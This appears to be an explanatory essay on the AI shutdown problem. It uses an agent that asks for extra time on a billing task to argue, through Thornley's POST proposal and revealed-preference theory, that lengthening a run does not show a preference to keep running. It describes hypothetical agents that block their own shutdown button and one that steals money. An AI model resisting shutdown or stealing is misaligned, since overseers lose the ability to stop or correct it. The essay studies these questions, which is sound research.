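# Why finishing a task does not show that an AI agent prefers to keep running

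## The claim under test and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a long series of steps, such as running code, searching the web and sending messages, and chooses most of those steps without human help. AI safety researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the problem of building an agent that does useful work and still lets people switch it off. Part of the problem is that an overseer has to work out, mostly from the agent's behavior, whether it has any preference about when its run ends.

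Agents now take on work long enough for the question to come up in ordinary use. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For assignments of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The hours measure human working time, so an agent's run may be much shorter or longer.

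### An agent that asks for more time

Suppose an operator gives an agent six hours to move 900 customer accounts into a new billing system and then check each one. Late in the sixth hour, the agent reports that 300 accounts remain unchecked and asks for three more hours. The operator agrees. The agent checks the rest, reports that the job is complete, and the run ends after the ninth hour. A colleague who reads the log says the agent clearly wants to keep running.

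Spelled out, the colleague's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The agent could have let its run end after six hours.
2. It acted to make the run longer instead, and it put the extra time to good use.
3. An agent that acts to make its run longer, when it could have let the run end, prefers longer runs to shorter ones.
4. So this agent prefers longer runs to shorter ones: it wants to keep running.

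The log supports the first two steps. The argument depends on the third, which is a general claim about agents that no single log could establish. The conclusion applies both to an agent that values running for its own sake and to one that ranks longer runs higher because more gets done in them. Either could have a reason to resist an early shutdown.

To tell whether an agent could do everything in the log without preferring longer runs, we need to define "prefers" and identify the options the agent chose between. Most of the terms come from *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025).

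### Runs, lengths and lotteries

A trajectory, or run, is one possible history of an agent, given as a sequence of alternating states and actions. Each state-action pair is one timestep, and the trajectory's length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. For an imaginary agent that makes paperclips, Thornley writes each run as a list of the number of clips made at each timestep. In ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ the agent makes five clips, then four, then shuts down. This run has length 2 because the shutdown does not count as a timestep. If one timestep is one hour, the billing run had length 9 and would have had length 6 without the extension.

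The definition has changed slightly. Thornley's earlier paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, measured length until someone presses a shutdown button. The newer definition counts steps until the agent shuts down, so it also covers an agent that stops because its time is up. Agents can affect length in undramatic ways. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving them visible ways to do so, such as sending a stop signal, requesting more time or spending resources to keep running.

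An agent rarely knows how long its run will last, so it chooses a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. Thornley writes 0.6|1| + 0.4|2| for a lottery with a 60% chance of a run of length 1 and a 40% chance of a run of length 2. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to the same set of lengths, even if the probabilities differ, as with 0.6|1| + 0.4|2| and 0.9|1| + 0.1|2|. The lottery 1|1|, a certainty of length 1, is not same-length with either, because it gives no chance of length 2.

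Two lotteries can be same-length even if they give each length very different probabilities. Suppose an agent will shut down at the first timestep with probability 0.99 if it allows shutdown and 0.01 if it resists, and otherwise at the second. Allowing and resisting are same-length lotteries because both give some probability to each length. Thornley argues that a competent agent only ever faces same-length lotteries. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero and updated its beliefs by conditioning on evidence, no later observation could raise that probability. It would also be willing to bet against that length on any terms.

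The billing agent's choice had this form too. Suppose, using invented numbers and only two run lengths for simplicity, that asking gave an 80% chance of a nine-hour run and a 20% chance of a six-hour run, since the operator might refuse. Saying nothing gave a 3% chance of nine hours, since the operator might extend the limit unasked, and a 97% chance of six. The agent chose between these two lotteries, each of which included both lengths, whereas the colleague describes a choice between a six-hour run and a nine-hour run.

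### Preference, indifference and gaps

"Wants" is ambiguous. Thornley's earlier paper lists four things that a preference for X over Y might involve: a disposition to choose X, to feel happier at the prospect of X, to represent X as more rewarding, or to judge X better. He keeps only the first. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would choose X deterministically, or every time, in a choice between the two. It lacks a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically, sometimes picking X and sometimes Y. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term and does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour. The restriction seems reasonable for shutdown, since an overseer has to deal with what the agent does. But an agent with no preference in this sense may still feel happier at the prospect of one option or judge it better.

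Under this strict definition, an agent that picks X ninety-nine times in a hundred lacks a preference between X and Y. The earlier paper uses "reliably" where the newer one uses "deterministically", but under both definitions an agent that sometimes picks each option lacks a preference. In the billing case, a single request for more time therefore doesn't show a preference, because an agent that chooses at random between asking and staying silent would also ask now and then.

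Other writers, including John Wentworth, define a lack of preference differently, as sticking with whatever the agent already has. By that definition, an agent that keeps running when it could stop might be showing no preference. Thornley objects that some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

An agent can lack a preference in two ways, and the difference matters. Suppose someone offers you a choice of two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills. You have no reason to care which you get, but if one had an extra dollar, you would take it every time. Thornley calls this indifference, meaning a lack of preference that any improvement or worsening, however small, turns into a preference. (An improved version of an option is any option that the agent prefers to the original.) Now suppose the choice is between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, at salaries that leave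 you undecided. Another dollar a year for the clown would probably leave you just as undecided. This is a preference gap, which Thornley calls a "preferential gap", meaning a lack of preference that survives when one option gets somewhat better or worse. An agent without any gaps has complete preferences, so for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

Thornley uses three ice cream choices, each unremarkable on its own, to show that gaps are ordinary even though they can look incoherent. On Monday a customer chooses at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday the shop has chocolate chips, and the customer chooses at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and the customer reliably chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

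No assignment of one utility number to each flavour fits all three days. Suppose u is such an assignment, with a higher number for one flavour than another exactly when the customer prefers it. On Monday the customer has no preference between pistachio and mint, so u(pistachio) = u(mint). On Tuesday the customer has no preference between pistachio and mint with chips, so u(pistachio) = u(mint with chips), and therefore u(mint) = u(mint with chips). But on Wednesday the customer prefers mint with chips to mint, so u(mint with chips) > u(mint), which is a contradiction. This counts against the single scale, and the customer has done nothing odd, at least on the behavioural definition of preference. Thornley acknowledges that philosophers dispute such cases on richer notions of preference.

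### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes training agents whose gaps lie between runs of different length. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between any pair of different-length trajectories. Suppose the billing agent satisfied POST and, among runs of equal length, preferred those in which it checked more accounts. If it were offered a direct choice between runs, it would choose as follows.

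| First run | Second run | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, 600 checked | 6 hours, 500 checked | the first, every time |
| 9 hours, 900 checked | 9 hours, 800 checked | the first, every time |
| 6 hours, 600 checked | 9 hours, 900 checked | sometimes one, sometimes the other |
| 6 hours, 600 checked | 9 hours, none checked | sometimes one, sometimes the other |

The ice-cream comparison fails in the last row. Thornley would always choose pistachio over mint with raisins, so his gap has limits. In POST, no improvement or worsening, however large, produces a preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley originally wrote the gap into the definition. The current wording requires only a lack of preference, but its two clauses together still produce gaps. If an agent prefers one nine-hour run to another, it still has no preference between either of them and any six-hour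 run, which is the same pattern as with the three flavours.

An agent that might pick nine idle hours could still be useful, because if Thornley is right about competent agents, they never face choices like those in the last two rows. They choose between same-length lotteries, and he allows preferences between those. Asking for more time and saying nothing were same-length lotteries, so the billing agent could have asked for more time on every such occasion without violating POST. That would be a firm preference by the behavioural definition. Whether a POST agent would ask depends on further conditions, chiefly Thornley's Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

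Thornley proposed POST because complete preferences make trouble for shutdown. A useful agent must prefer some runs to others of the same length, say a long run in which it earns $2 to a long run in which it earns $1. Take any short run and suppose the agent's preferences are complete. If it lacks a preference between the short run and the $1 run, it must be indifferent, so the improvement from $1 to $2 makes it prefer the $2 run to the short one. If instead it lacks a preference between the short run and the $2 run, the same reasoning makes it prefer the short run to the $1 run. It can be tied with at most one of them, and adding long runs worth $3 and $4 leaves at most one tie among the four. Thornley likens this to a knife edge. Make the long run slightly better and the agent has an incentive to delay shutdown; make it slightly worse and the agent has an incentive to bring shutdown about.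 POST removes the edge by giving up completeness. In its favour Thornley adds that POST is a simple condition, and so perhaps easier to train than full agreement with human wishes or a dependable aversion to resisting shutdown, both of which depend on complicated human preferences. (He used to call the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.)

*The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the governance of AI agents, describes the same tension in Thornley's theorems. According to the article, the traits that make an agent useful, including telling options apart and being patient over time, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is less convinced that the theorems are cause for much worry. He argues that they need substantial further assumptions to show that an agent heading for catastrophe would be hard to shut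 down, and that the technical remedies reduce performance enough that the loss should be examined.

Thorstad doubts that developers need anything like POST. Whether or not they do, one possible agent that lengthens its run without preferring longer runs would refute the colleague's third premise, because the premise is about every agent that lengthens its run. Thornley's own account does give the colleague some support for thinking such an agent is unlikely in practice. In the standard training environments, where the agent can always tell which state it is in, there is always a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Agents trained all the way to such a policy may have complete preferences, in which case POST would have to come from a deliberate change to training.

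### Working well and ranking lengths

The colleague's remark treats two questions as one. The first is whether the agent works well within a run of a given length, for example whether it checks more accounts in nine hours than it might have. The second is whether it ranks runs of different lengths, so that it would always choose a nine-hour run over a six-hour one. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) separates these questions by calling an agent useful if it pursues its goals well at each length and neutral if it chooses stochastically between lengths. Its training method aims to make agents both useful and neutral, and Cullen and colleagues build on that method.

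An agent could have either trait without the other. A slow, careless agent might take the longer run whenever it was offered, and a very capable one might have no preference about length. In the billing case, the 900 checked accounts are good evidence of capability but almost no evidence of a preference about run length. The request for more time doesn't isolate such a preference either, because the extra hours were also the means of finishing an assigned job. Once the job was done, the agent reported that and let the run end instead of looking for more to check. That counts a little against the colleague's claim, though an agent that expected the operator to refuse a second extension might have stopped there too.

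## Working out what different agents would do with the same task

The colleague's third premise covers every agent that acts to make its run longer. One way to check it is to specify three agents completely, give them the same task and calculate what each would do. All three care about output, meaning whatever the task produces, such as checked accounts or dollars in a user's bank account.

The gap agent satisfies POST and Neutrality+, and among runs of equal length it prefers more output to less. The output maximiser takes the option with the highest expected total output, so it prefers a longer run whenever the extra time would produce something. The step counter does the same calculation but adds a value b for every step it runs. If b is 0.5, it values an idle step as much as half a unit of output. If b is −0.5, each step lowers its total by half a unit. If b is 0, it behaves exactly like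 the output maximiser.

### Adding up utilities across run lengths

Take two same-length lotteries, X and Y, with finitely many possible lengths. Let X₁ stand for what X gives if the run lasts one step, X₂ for what it gives if the run lasts two, and so on. Under Thornley's Neutrality+, the agent chooses X over Y every time if

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ) > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + … + uₙ(Yₙ),

with one term for each length that the two options might produce. Each term is an expected utility, so uncertainty about output counts in the usual way: a two-step run that yields 0 or 4 with equal chances contributes 2. But an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would also multiply each term by the probability of that length, and the gap agent does not. It behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect how long it will run. Thornley stresses that the likeness is only in behaviour. The agent may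 know perfectly well that it can change its run length.

The sum makes sense only if the terms share a unit. For each length, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of that length satisfy the four standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity). This yields a utility function for each length but no common scale across lengths. The axioms alone therefore don't determine whether a dollar earned in a one-step run counts for as much as a dollar earned in a two-step run.

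Thornley sets the exchange rate with a device he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose an agent works to increase a user's bank balance and faces two lotteries, each with an even chance of a one-step or a two-step run. Early pays the user $1 only if the run lasts one step, and Late pays $1 only if it lasts two. If the agent is indifferent between Early and Late, the dollar adds the same utility at both lengths. Choosing randomly between them would not be enough to show indifference, since the agent might have a preference gap. A developer would also have to train the agent to always choose an improved version of either lottery, such as an Early that pays $2, over the other lottery. Given transitivity and a weak independence condition, Thornley proves that one such pair settles the exchange rate between two lengths for all other pairs.

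The yardstick sets the size of a unit of utility for each run length, but not the zero point. This doesn't affect the comparison, because adding 100 to the utility of every two-step run would raise both sides by 100.

### When the agent's choice cannot change its run length

In a case Thornley calls Exploit or Invest, an agent that tries to increase the user's bank balance can take one of two actions. Exploit earns $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, while Invest earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Whichever the agent chooses, the run has a 0.01 chance of ending after the first step and otherwise ends after the second.

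Plain Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. In its precise form, it requires the agent to choose an option that is better at some possible length and no worse at any, but Exploit is better if the run lasts one step and Invest if it lasts two. Under Neutrality+, assuming a dollar counts equally at both lengths, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the gap agent invests. The output maximiser compares an expected $1 with an expected $2.97 and also invests. The step counter expects to run for 1.99 steps under either option, so it adds 1.99b to both figures and invests too, whatever b is.

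The same numbers show how Thornley gets from Neutrality to Neutrality+. Each lottery can be written as a pair, with its utility in a one-step run first and in a two-step run second. Invest is (0, 3) and Exploit is (1, 1). A third lottery is worth (0, 2.5) and has an even chance of each length. Invest is as good as this lottery in a one-step run and better in a two-step run, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest. By the yardstick, the agent is indifferent between the third lottery and (1.2, 1.3), which moves 1.2 units from the two-step run to the one-step run. Since (1.2, 1.3) is better than Exploit at both lengths, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit by transitivity.

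The gap agent's choice depends on the exchange rate. It would exploit if a dollar in a one-step run counted for more than twice as much as a dollar in a two-step run. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, its two sums would be 1 and 2.97, the same as the output maximiser's. Thornley notes that developers could set the scales so that a gap agent acts as if it assigned any chosen probabilities to the lengths. So for any fixed set of probabilities, some gap agent makes the same choices as the output maximiser.

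The disappearance of b is an instance of a general result. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser gets extra utility c(1) for any one-step run, c(2) for any two-step run, and so on. An option's expected utility then changes by p(1)c(1) + p(2)c(2) + …, where p(1) and p(2) are the probabilities of those lengths. If two options give every length the same probability, both change by the same amount, so the agent makes the same choice as before. This holds whatever pattern the extra amounts follow, including a large bonus for lasting past step 100 or a penalty for stopping early. In the billing case, if the operator had fixed the end of the run in advance and the agent could not move it, a thousand well-checked accounts would be no evidence about b.

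The result also covers some conduct that looks like self-protection but is part of doing the task. Thornley describes a rubbish-collecting robot that can cross a road through traffic or wait for a gap. Either way, it will receive its shutdown signal after four steps. If it crosses at once, it is equally likely to earn 1 unit at each of the four steps or to be hit and earn nothing. If it waits, it loses the first step and earns 1 unit at each of the other three. The gap agent compares an expected 2 units with 3 and waits. The output maximiser and the step counter also wait, for any b. Length here means the time until shutdown, so a run still has length 4 if the robot is hit.

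A per-step value matters when the options differ in how long the run will last. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They model death as the point after which the agent receives no further observations or rewards, which gives death an implicit value of zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards down by 1, so that they range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, is enough to reverse its behaviour. Discounting aside, this is the same as setting b to −1. In the usual models of reinforcement learning, where rewards never stop, the same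 change would not affect the agent's behaviour.

### When good work makes the run longer

The colleague might accept all this and point out that the billing agent did change its run length. So here is an example with invented numbers. An operator reviews an agent's work after one step and decides whether to allow a second. The agent can work in two ways, Quick or Thorough, and both yield 1 unit of output in the first step. With Quick, the chance of a second step is 0.5, and that step would yield 1 more unit. Thorough impresses the operator, which raises the chance to 0.8, and it also lays the groundwork for the second step to yield 3 more units.

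| Option | One-step run | Two-step run | Neutrality+ sum | Expected output | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 unit, chance 0.5 | 2 units, chance 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Thorough | 1 unit, chance 0.2 | 4 units, chance 0.8 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The gap agent takes Thorough every time, which lengthens its expected run. Plain Neutrality already requires this choice, because Thorough ties with Quick in a one-step run and beats it in a two-step run. Yet the gap agent has no preference for the longer run. If Thorough's chance of a second step fell from 0.8 to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the sums would still be 3 and 5, so the gap agent would still take Thorough, even though its expected run would then be 1.1 steps instead of the 1.5 it would get with Quick. The output maximiser would switch to Quick, because Quick's expected output would be 1.5 and Thorough's would be 1.3.

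In the original case, the step counter compares 1.5 + 1.5b with 3.4 + 1.8b. It takes Thorough whenever b is above about −6.3, so its choice barely narrows down b. Some agents that take Thorough prefer to stop early. Suppose b is −4. A one-step run is then worth −3, a two-step run under Quick is worth −6, and a two-step run under Thorough is worth −4, so the agent prefers a one-step run to either of the longer ones. But neither option guarantees a one-step run, and Quick has an even chance of a second step that earns very little. Quick is worth −4.5 on average and Thorough −3.8, so the agent takes Thorough, which will probably keep it running. The same is true for every b between about −6.3 and −3.

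The third premise is therefore false even for agents with complete preferences. An agent may lengthen its run while having no preference about its length, or while preferring to stop sooner.

The billing agent's request for more time needs separate treatment because asking for time is different from working thoroughly. Suppose a six-hour run means 600 checked accounts and a nine-hour run means 900, whether or not the agent asks. Under Neutrality+, asking and staying silent both score 600 + 900 = 1,500, so the gap agent would sometimes ask and sometimes not. If writing the request took as long as checking one account, asking would score 599 + 899 = 1,498, and the gap agent would always stay silent. The output maximiser also considers how likely each run length is. With the probabilities used earlier (an 80% chance of nine hours after asking and 3% after silence), it expects 840 checked accounts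 if it asks and the request takes no time, and 609 if it stays silent. It would therefore ask even if the request took considerable time to write.

That partly supports the colleague. If a request reduces the agent's output and its only other effect is to make a longer run more likely, Neutrality+ rules it out. But requests usually have further effects, and this one also told the operator that 300 accounts remained unchecked. If the agent valued that warning as much as five checks in a six-hour run, and not at all in a nine-hour run that finished the job, asking would score 604 + 899 = 1,503 and the gap agent would ask every time. Before inferring a preference from the request, the colleague would need to know how much the agent valued it at a fixed run length.

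### Blocking a shutdown by accident

The same reasoning applies to some behaviour that an observer might call shutdown resistance. In an example Thornley calls Paperclip Factory, developers have trained an agent to be neutral about how long it runs, but it cares only about making paperclips, which is not what they intended. The agent builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that can shut it down, so people can no longer reach the button.

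Thornley's main argument that neutral agents allow shutdown depends on resistance using resources that the agent could otherwise put toward its goals. That is normally true, but not here, since the agent puts everything into making paperclips and blocks the button as a side effect. He calls this accidental resistance, and says that if the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone.

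Moving the button would separate the two agents, as an example with invented numbers shows. The convenient site yields 10 clips per step and a second site yields 9. The chance of a second step is 0.95 if the button is covered and 0.5 if it is left clear. When the button is under the convenient site, the gap agent scores that site at 10 + 20 = 30 and the second at 9 + 18 = 27. The output maximiser expects 19.5 clips from the convenient site and 13.5 from the second, so both agents build on the button. If the button is moved to the second site, the gap agent's scores stay the same, so it still builds on the convenient site and leaves the button clear. The output maximiser now expects 15 clips from the convenient site and 17.55 from the second, so it builds on the second site and covers the button.

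A single incident of a blocked button doesn't show which of these agents blocked it. The blocking still matters for safety, because people can't stop the factory in either case. Thornley proposes having several separate ways to shut an agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. He also considers that an agent might build other agents to help with the work, and that some of those might resist shutdown. He thinks it would more likely make exact copies of itself, since copying is easy and the copies would also be neutral, whereas a capable non-neutral agent would take further training to make.

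### Whether a good record counts against gaps

If the gap agent ignores how its choices affect run length, it should sometimes do worse than an agent that considers this. A long record of excellent work might then be evidence that an agent has no gaps, though the strength of that evidence depends on which tasks are in the record.

The difference is extreme in one of Thornley's examples, where an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it works legally, it has a 0.99 chance of a second step that earns a further $100. If it steals, that chance is only 0.01, because it is likely to be shut down. The gap agent compares 1 + 101 = 102 for working with 2 + 102 = 104 for stealing, so it steals. The user's expected gain is $100 from the work and $3 from the theft. An output maximiser would work, as would a step counter with any b above about −99. Thornley considers the gap agent's recklessness a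 real but limited drawback, because people could still shut the agent down and retrain it. If it learned to value a stolen $2 at nothing, it would compare 102 for working with 100 for stealing, so it would work.

Thorstad uses a small grid to argue that neutrality can hurt an agent's performance. The agent collects coins and can press a button that lengthens its run. An ordinary trained agent will often press the button and collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only some of the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect in a longer run. The grid's designer can therefore make the loss as large as they like by adding coins that only a longer run can reach. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid.

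Thornley's answer to this kind of comparison is that the tax dodger reasons badly because he prefers to stay out of jail and his choice affects whether he does. The gap agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. That seems right about the agent's rationality, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the coins.

A record therefore counts against the gap agent if it contains many tasks like the theft case, in which output depended heavily on the agent's staying in operation, and the agent consistently protected its future output. A record of tasks like Exploit or Invest doesn't count either way. The billing log contains no choice like the one in the theft case, unless the request for more time was one.

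### Whether a preference to continue is the simpler explanation

The colleague can concede that a gap agent might have produced the log, but still argue that an agent that prefers to keep running is the more ordinary explanation. On this view, we should favour the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the facts.

Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by a ratio, the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the colleague initially thinks a preference to continue is four times as likely as a preference gap. The log then shows 200 choices like Exploit or Invest, each of which had probability 1 under both hypotheses. The ratio is therefore 1, so the odds are still four to one, and a longer log of the same kind wouldn't change them.

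The ratio isn't always 1. Suppose asking for time carries no penalty and has no other effect. A gap agent that asks half the time would then have about a one in a thousand chance of making ten requests on ten occasions, while an output maximiser would be certain to make them. Ten such requests would therefore be strong evidence against that gap agent. Choosing Thorough over Quick does not change the odds, because the gap agent and every step counter that prefers the longer run would make that choice. Only step counters with b below about −6.3 choose Quick, and they would rather stop early.

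Where the ratio is 1, the colleague needs an independent reason for the initial odds. Simplicity could be that reason, but it is not obvious which hypothesis it favours. An agent that values running for its own sake needs an extra number, b, that the output maximiser does not need. The gap agent's formula is the output maximiser's without the probabilities of the lengths, but it also needs an exchange rate between lengths. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a related limit for agents that may choose badly.

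Standard training environments may push agents towards complete preferences, which is a better reason to lower the initial odds of gaps in an agent that nobody has trained to have them. But this doesn't favour a positive b over a negative one, since step counters of both kinds have complete preferences.

Another possible reason for an agent to prefer a longer run is instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that certain means, including self-preservation, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may conflict with staying in operation. Even if running longer would serve one goal, whether the agent tries to do so depends on its other goals and how much weight they carry. The gap agent shows that even a single goal may not be enough, since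 it has no preference for a longer run even though it could produce more paperclips in one.

Formal results in this area often rely on counting possible goals. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes an argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. One of its objections is that knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about what that agent will do. Thorstad objects similarly to a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that would have done well in training. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that don't by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that a patient agent could keep returning to. With enough such states, the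 functions that favour shutdown become a small minority. Thorstad replies that trained models apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations, so the functions aren't equally likely. If he is right, the colleague can't get initial odds from the count alone and would need evidence about what this agent learned in training.

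## What a record of choices can and cannot identify

The colleague infers the agent's preferences from what it did. Economists do the same with consumers and call the method revealed preference theory. If a shopper buys tea when coffee was on the shelf at the same price, an economist concludes that the shopper likes tea at least as much as coffee. With a longer record, the economist can ask whether a single ranking could explain all the choices, and how much of that ranking the choices determine.

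### From choices to a ranking

A menu is any set of available options. The theory assumes that an observer knows which option or options a person would be willing to take from each menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) give the standard definitions in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. A person reveals x to be at least as good as y if they would be willing to take x from some menu that also contains y.

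The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, or WARP, is a consistency condition on such choices. If a person has revealed x to be at least as good as y, and would take y from a menu that contains both, WARP requires that the person also be willing to take x from that menu. For example, if a diner would take either soup or salad at lunch, and would take the soup from a longer dinner menu that also includes the salad, the diner must be willing to take the salad at dinner too.

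Anyone who satisfies WARP on every menu chooses as if from a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and always takes one of the highest-ranked options available. The completeness comes from the set-up, so it doesn't show that the person has complete preferences. The person has to take something from every menu, including every menu of two, so for any pair the observer will record at least one option as no worse than the other. If a diner can't compare soup with salad but has to choose one, the observer will still record that choice as no worse than the other. An agent at the end of its time limit is in much the same position, because its run will either stop or go on.

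### One choice with three explanations

Suppose an agent can choose between a six-hour run and a nine-hour run, and takes the nine-hour run. It may prefer the longer run, in which case it would make the same choice every time. It may instead be indifferent or have a preference gap, and have just happened to pick the longer run this time. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, makes the general point that someone with complete preferences could have made any choice that an undecided person makes from a pair.

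Repeating the offer solves part of the problem. If the agent takes the nine-hour run twenty times out of twenty, a preference is by far the better explanation. If it takes it eleven times out of twenty, it has no preference in Thornley's strict sense. But the observer still can't tell whether the agent is indifferent or has a preferential gap, because either kind of agent could keep splitting its choices this way indefinitely.

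Someone who was indifferent among all the options could have produced any record that shows only one choice from each menu. Such a record therefore cannot show that a person's preferences are incomplete, however many menus it covers. The observer needs to know that some of the choices reflect a preference rather than indifference, either because the person repeats them or because the person gives up something valuable to make them.

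### Patterns across several menus

Economists commonly believed that any preferences revealed by choices must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute this. They replace the weak axiom of revealed preference with a weaker axiom and show that, given some other standard assumptions, an observer can work out from a person's choices which options they are indifferent between and which they can't decide between.

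WARP requires a person to be willing to take x from a menu if they have revealed x to be at least as good as some option they would take from it. The weaker axiom requires this only if they have revealed x to be at least as good as every such option.

Thornley illustrates the difference with an ice cream customer. Suppose that on Thursday the shop has all three flavours, pistachio, mint and mint with chips. The customer sometimes takes pistachio and sometimes mint with chips, but never plain mint.

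| Menu | What the customer sometimes takes |
|---|---|
| pistachio, mint | either |
| pistachio, mint with chips | either |
| mint, mint with chips | only mint with chips |
| all three | pistachio or mint with chips |

These choices violate WARP. The customer has revealed mint to be at least as good as pistachio, and would take pistachio from the full menu, so WARP requires the customer to be willing to take mint from it too. The weaker axiom doesn't require this, because the customer has never revealed mint to be at least as good as mint with chips. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a pattern of this form, in which a person who would take either of two options chooses each with equal probability. They conclude that the person can't both have a complete ranking and randomise only between the best options. They think it more reasonable to suppose that the person is undecided about two of the comparisons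 and sure of the third.

The pattern also lets us define indifference without assuming completeness. A person is indifferent between two options if they never firmly choose either over the other and treat both the same way when comparing them with any third option. The customer isn't indifferent between pistachio and mint, because they firmly choose mint with chips over mint but not over pistachio.

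The definition therefore depends on a suitable third option. If the record covers only two options and the customer sometimes takes each, the customer counts as indifferent between them by default. To find a gap, an overseer who has offered an agent only the same short run and the same long run must add a better or worse version of one of them.

Random errors cause more trouble because Ok and Tserenjigmid's criterion for indifference depends only on whether a person ever takes an option, not how often. Someone who takes every option at least occasionally meets it automatically. In their example, a person who takes x over y 99% of the time meets the criterion, even though a preference with occasional mistakes is the more natural explanation. Researchers often model learning agents as taking every action sometimes but better actions more often.

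How often such choosers pick each option can still be informative. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a person with a complete ranking who usually takes the best option but occasionally experiments with others, choosing lower-ranked options less often. If this person takes two options equally often when only those two are available, the options must be tied. Suppose a customer splits evenly between pistachio and mint, and evenly between pistachio and mint with chips, but takes mint with chips more often than mint whenever both are available. Under this model, the even splits imply that all three flavours are tied, but the last pattern implies that mint with chips ranks above mint. The customer's choices therefore can't be explained by a complete ranking with occasional experimentation.

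The argument depends on exactly even splits, which no finite sample can establish. A customer who took mint with chips over pistachio 51% of the time, and pistachio over mint 51% of the time, could still have a complete ranking. But if that customer took mint with chips over mint nearly every time, a complete ranking would require oddly uneven experimentation that almost hid the customer's preferences in the first two comparisons while barely affecting the third.

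### Letting people decline to choose

Danan instead lets people postpone the choice. He assumes that a person is undecided between two options if and only if they would strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either option now.

To test whether people's preferences are complete, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer recruited subjects for two sessions. Each choice was between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains, and subjects could commit at once or wait. Some might have waited only because they didn't mind when they chose, so the experimenters checked whether subjects would still postpone when committing at once earned a small extra gain. Their measure of indecisiveness was significantly above zero and stable across the range of riskiness they considered.

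In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues compared people who had to choose with people who could pay a small cost to defer. In two experiments with real goods, the choices people made were generally more consistent when they could defer. A model with incomplete preferences also explained the combined record of choices and deferrals better than ordinary rational choice did. If the same is true elsewhere, forcing a choice can add noise to a record as well as hide indecision.

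*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) goes further by letting people choose several options at once. An earlier draft, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), gives the details. Each of 282 subjects started with some cash and went through 50 menus, selecting as many options from each as they liked. The menus were drawn from six options, each a pair of £10 gift cards. At the end, one menu was drawn at random to determine the subject's reward, and the subject chose from it again. Subjects who chose something they had selected from that menu earlier kept all their cash, and those who switched lost part of it. Anyone who had selected the whole menu kept the cash and received one of its options at random.

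A person who is indifferent among all the options on a menu loses nothing by selecting them all, while anyone who thinks some of them are worse risks ending up with one of those. In the forced-choice treatment, subjects had to select at least one option. In the free-choice treatment, they could postpone the choice, which gave them no new information and carried a small cost if that menu came up at the end.

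Gerasimou compared each person's decisions with three models. In the first, utility maximisation, the person selects the top options in a complete ranking. The other two allow incomplete preferences. In one, the person selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats. In the other, the person selects an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise declines to choose.

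About 55% of subjects made choices that one of these models explained well. Utility maximisation was the best fit for 33% of subjects and incomplete preferences for 22%. According to the earlier draft, the preferences recovered from nearly two thirds of the incomplete group showed the predicted distinction between indifference and indecision. Gaps in preferences therefore seem to be fairly common, even for choices as simple as gift cards. But these records were unusually rich, and about 45% of subjects still didn't fit any of the models well.

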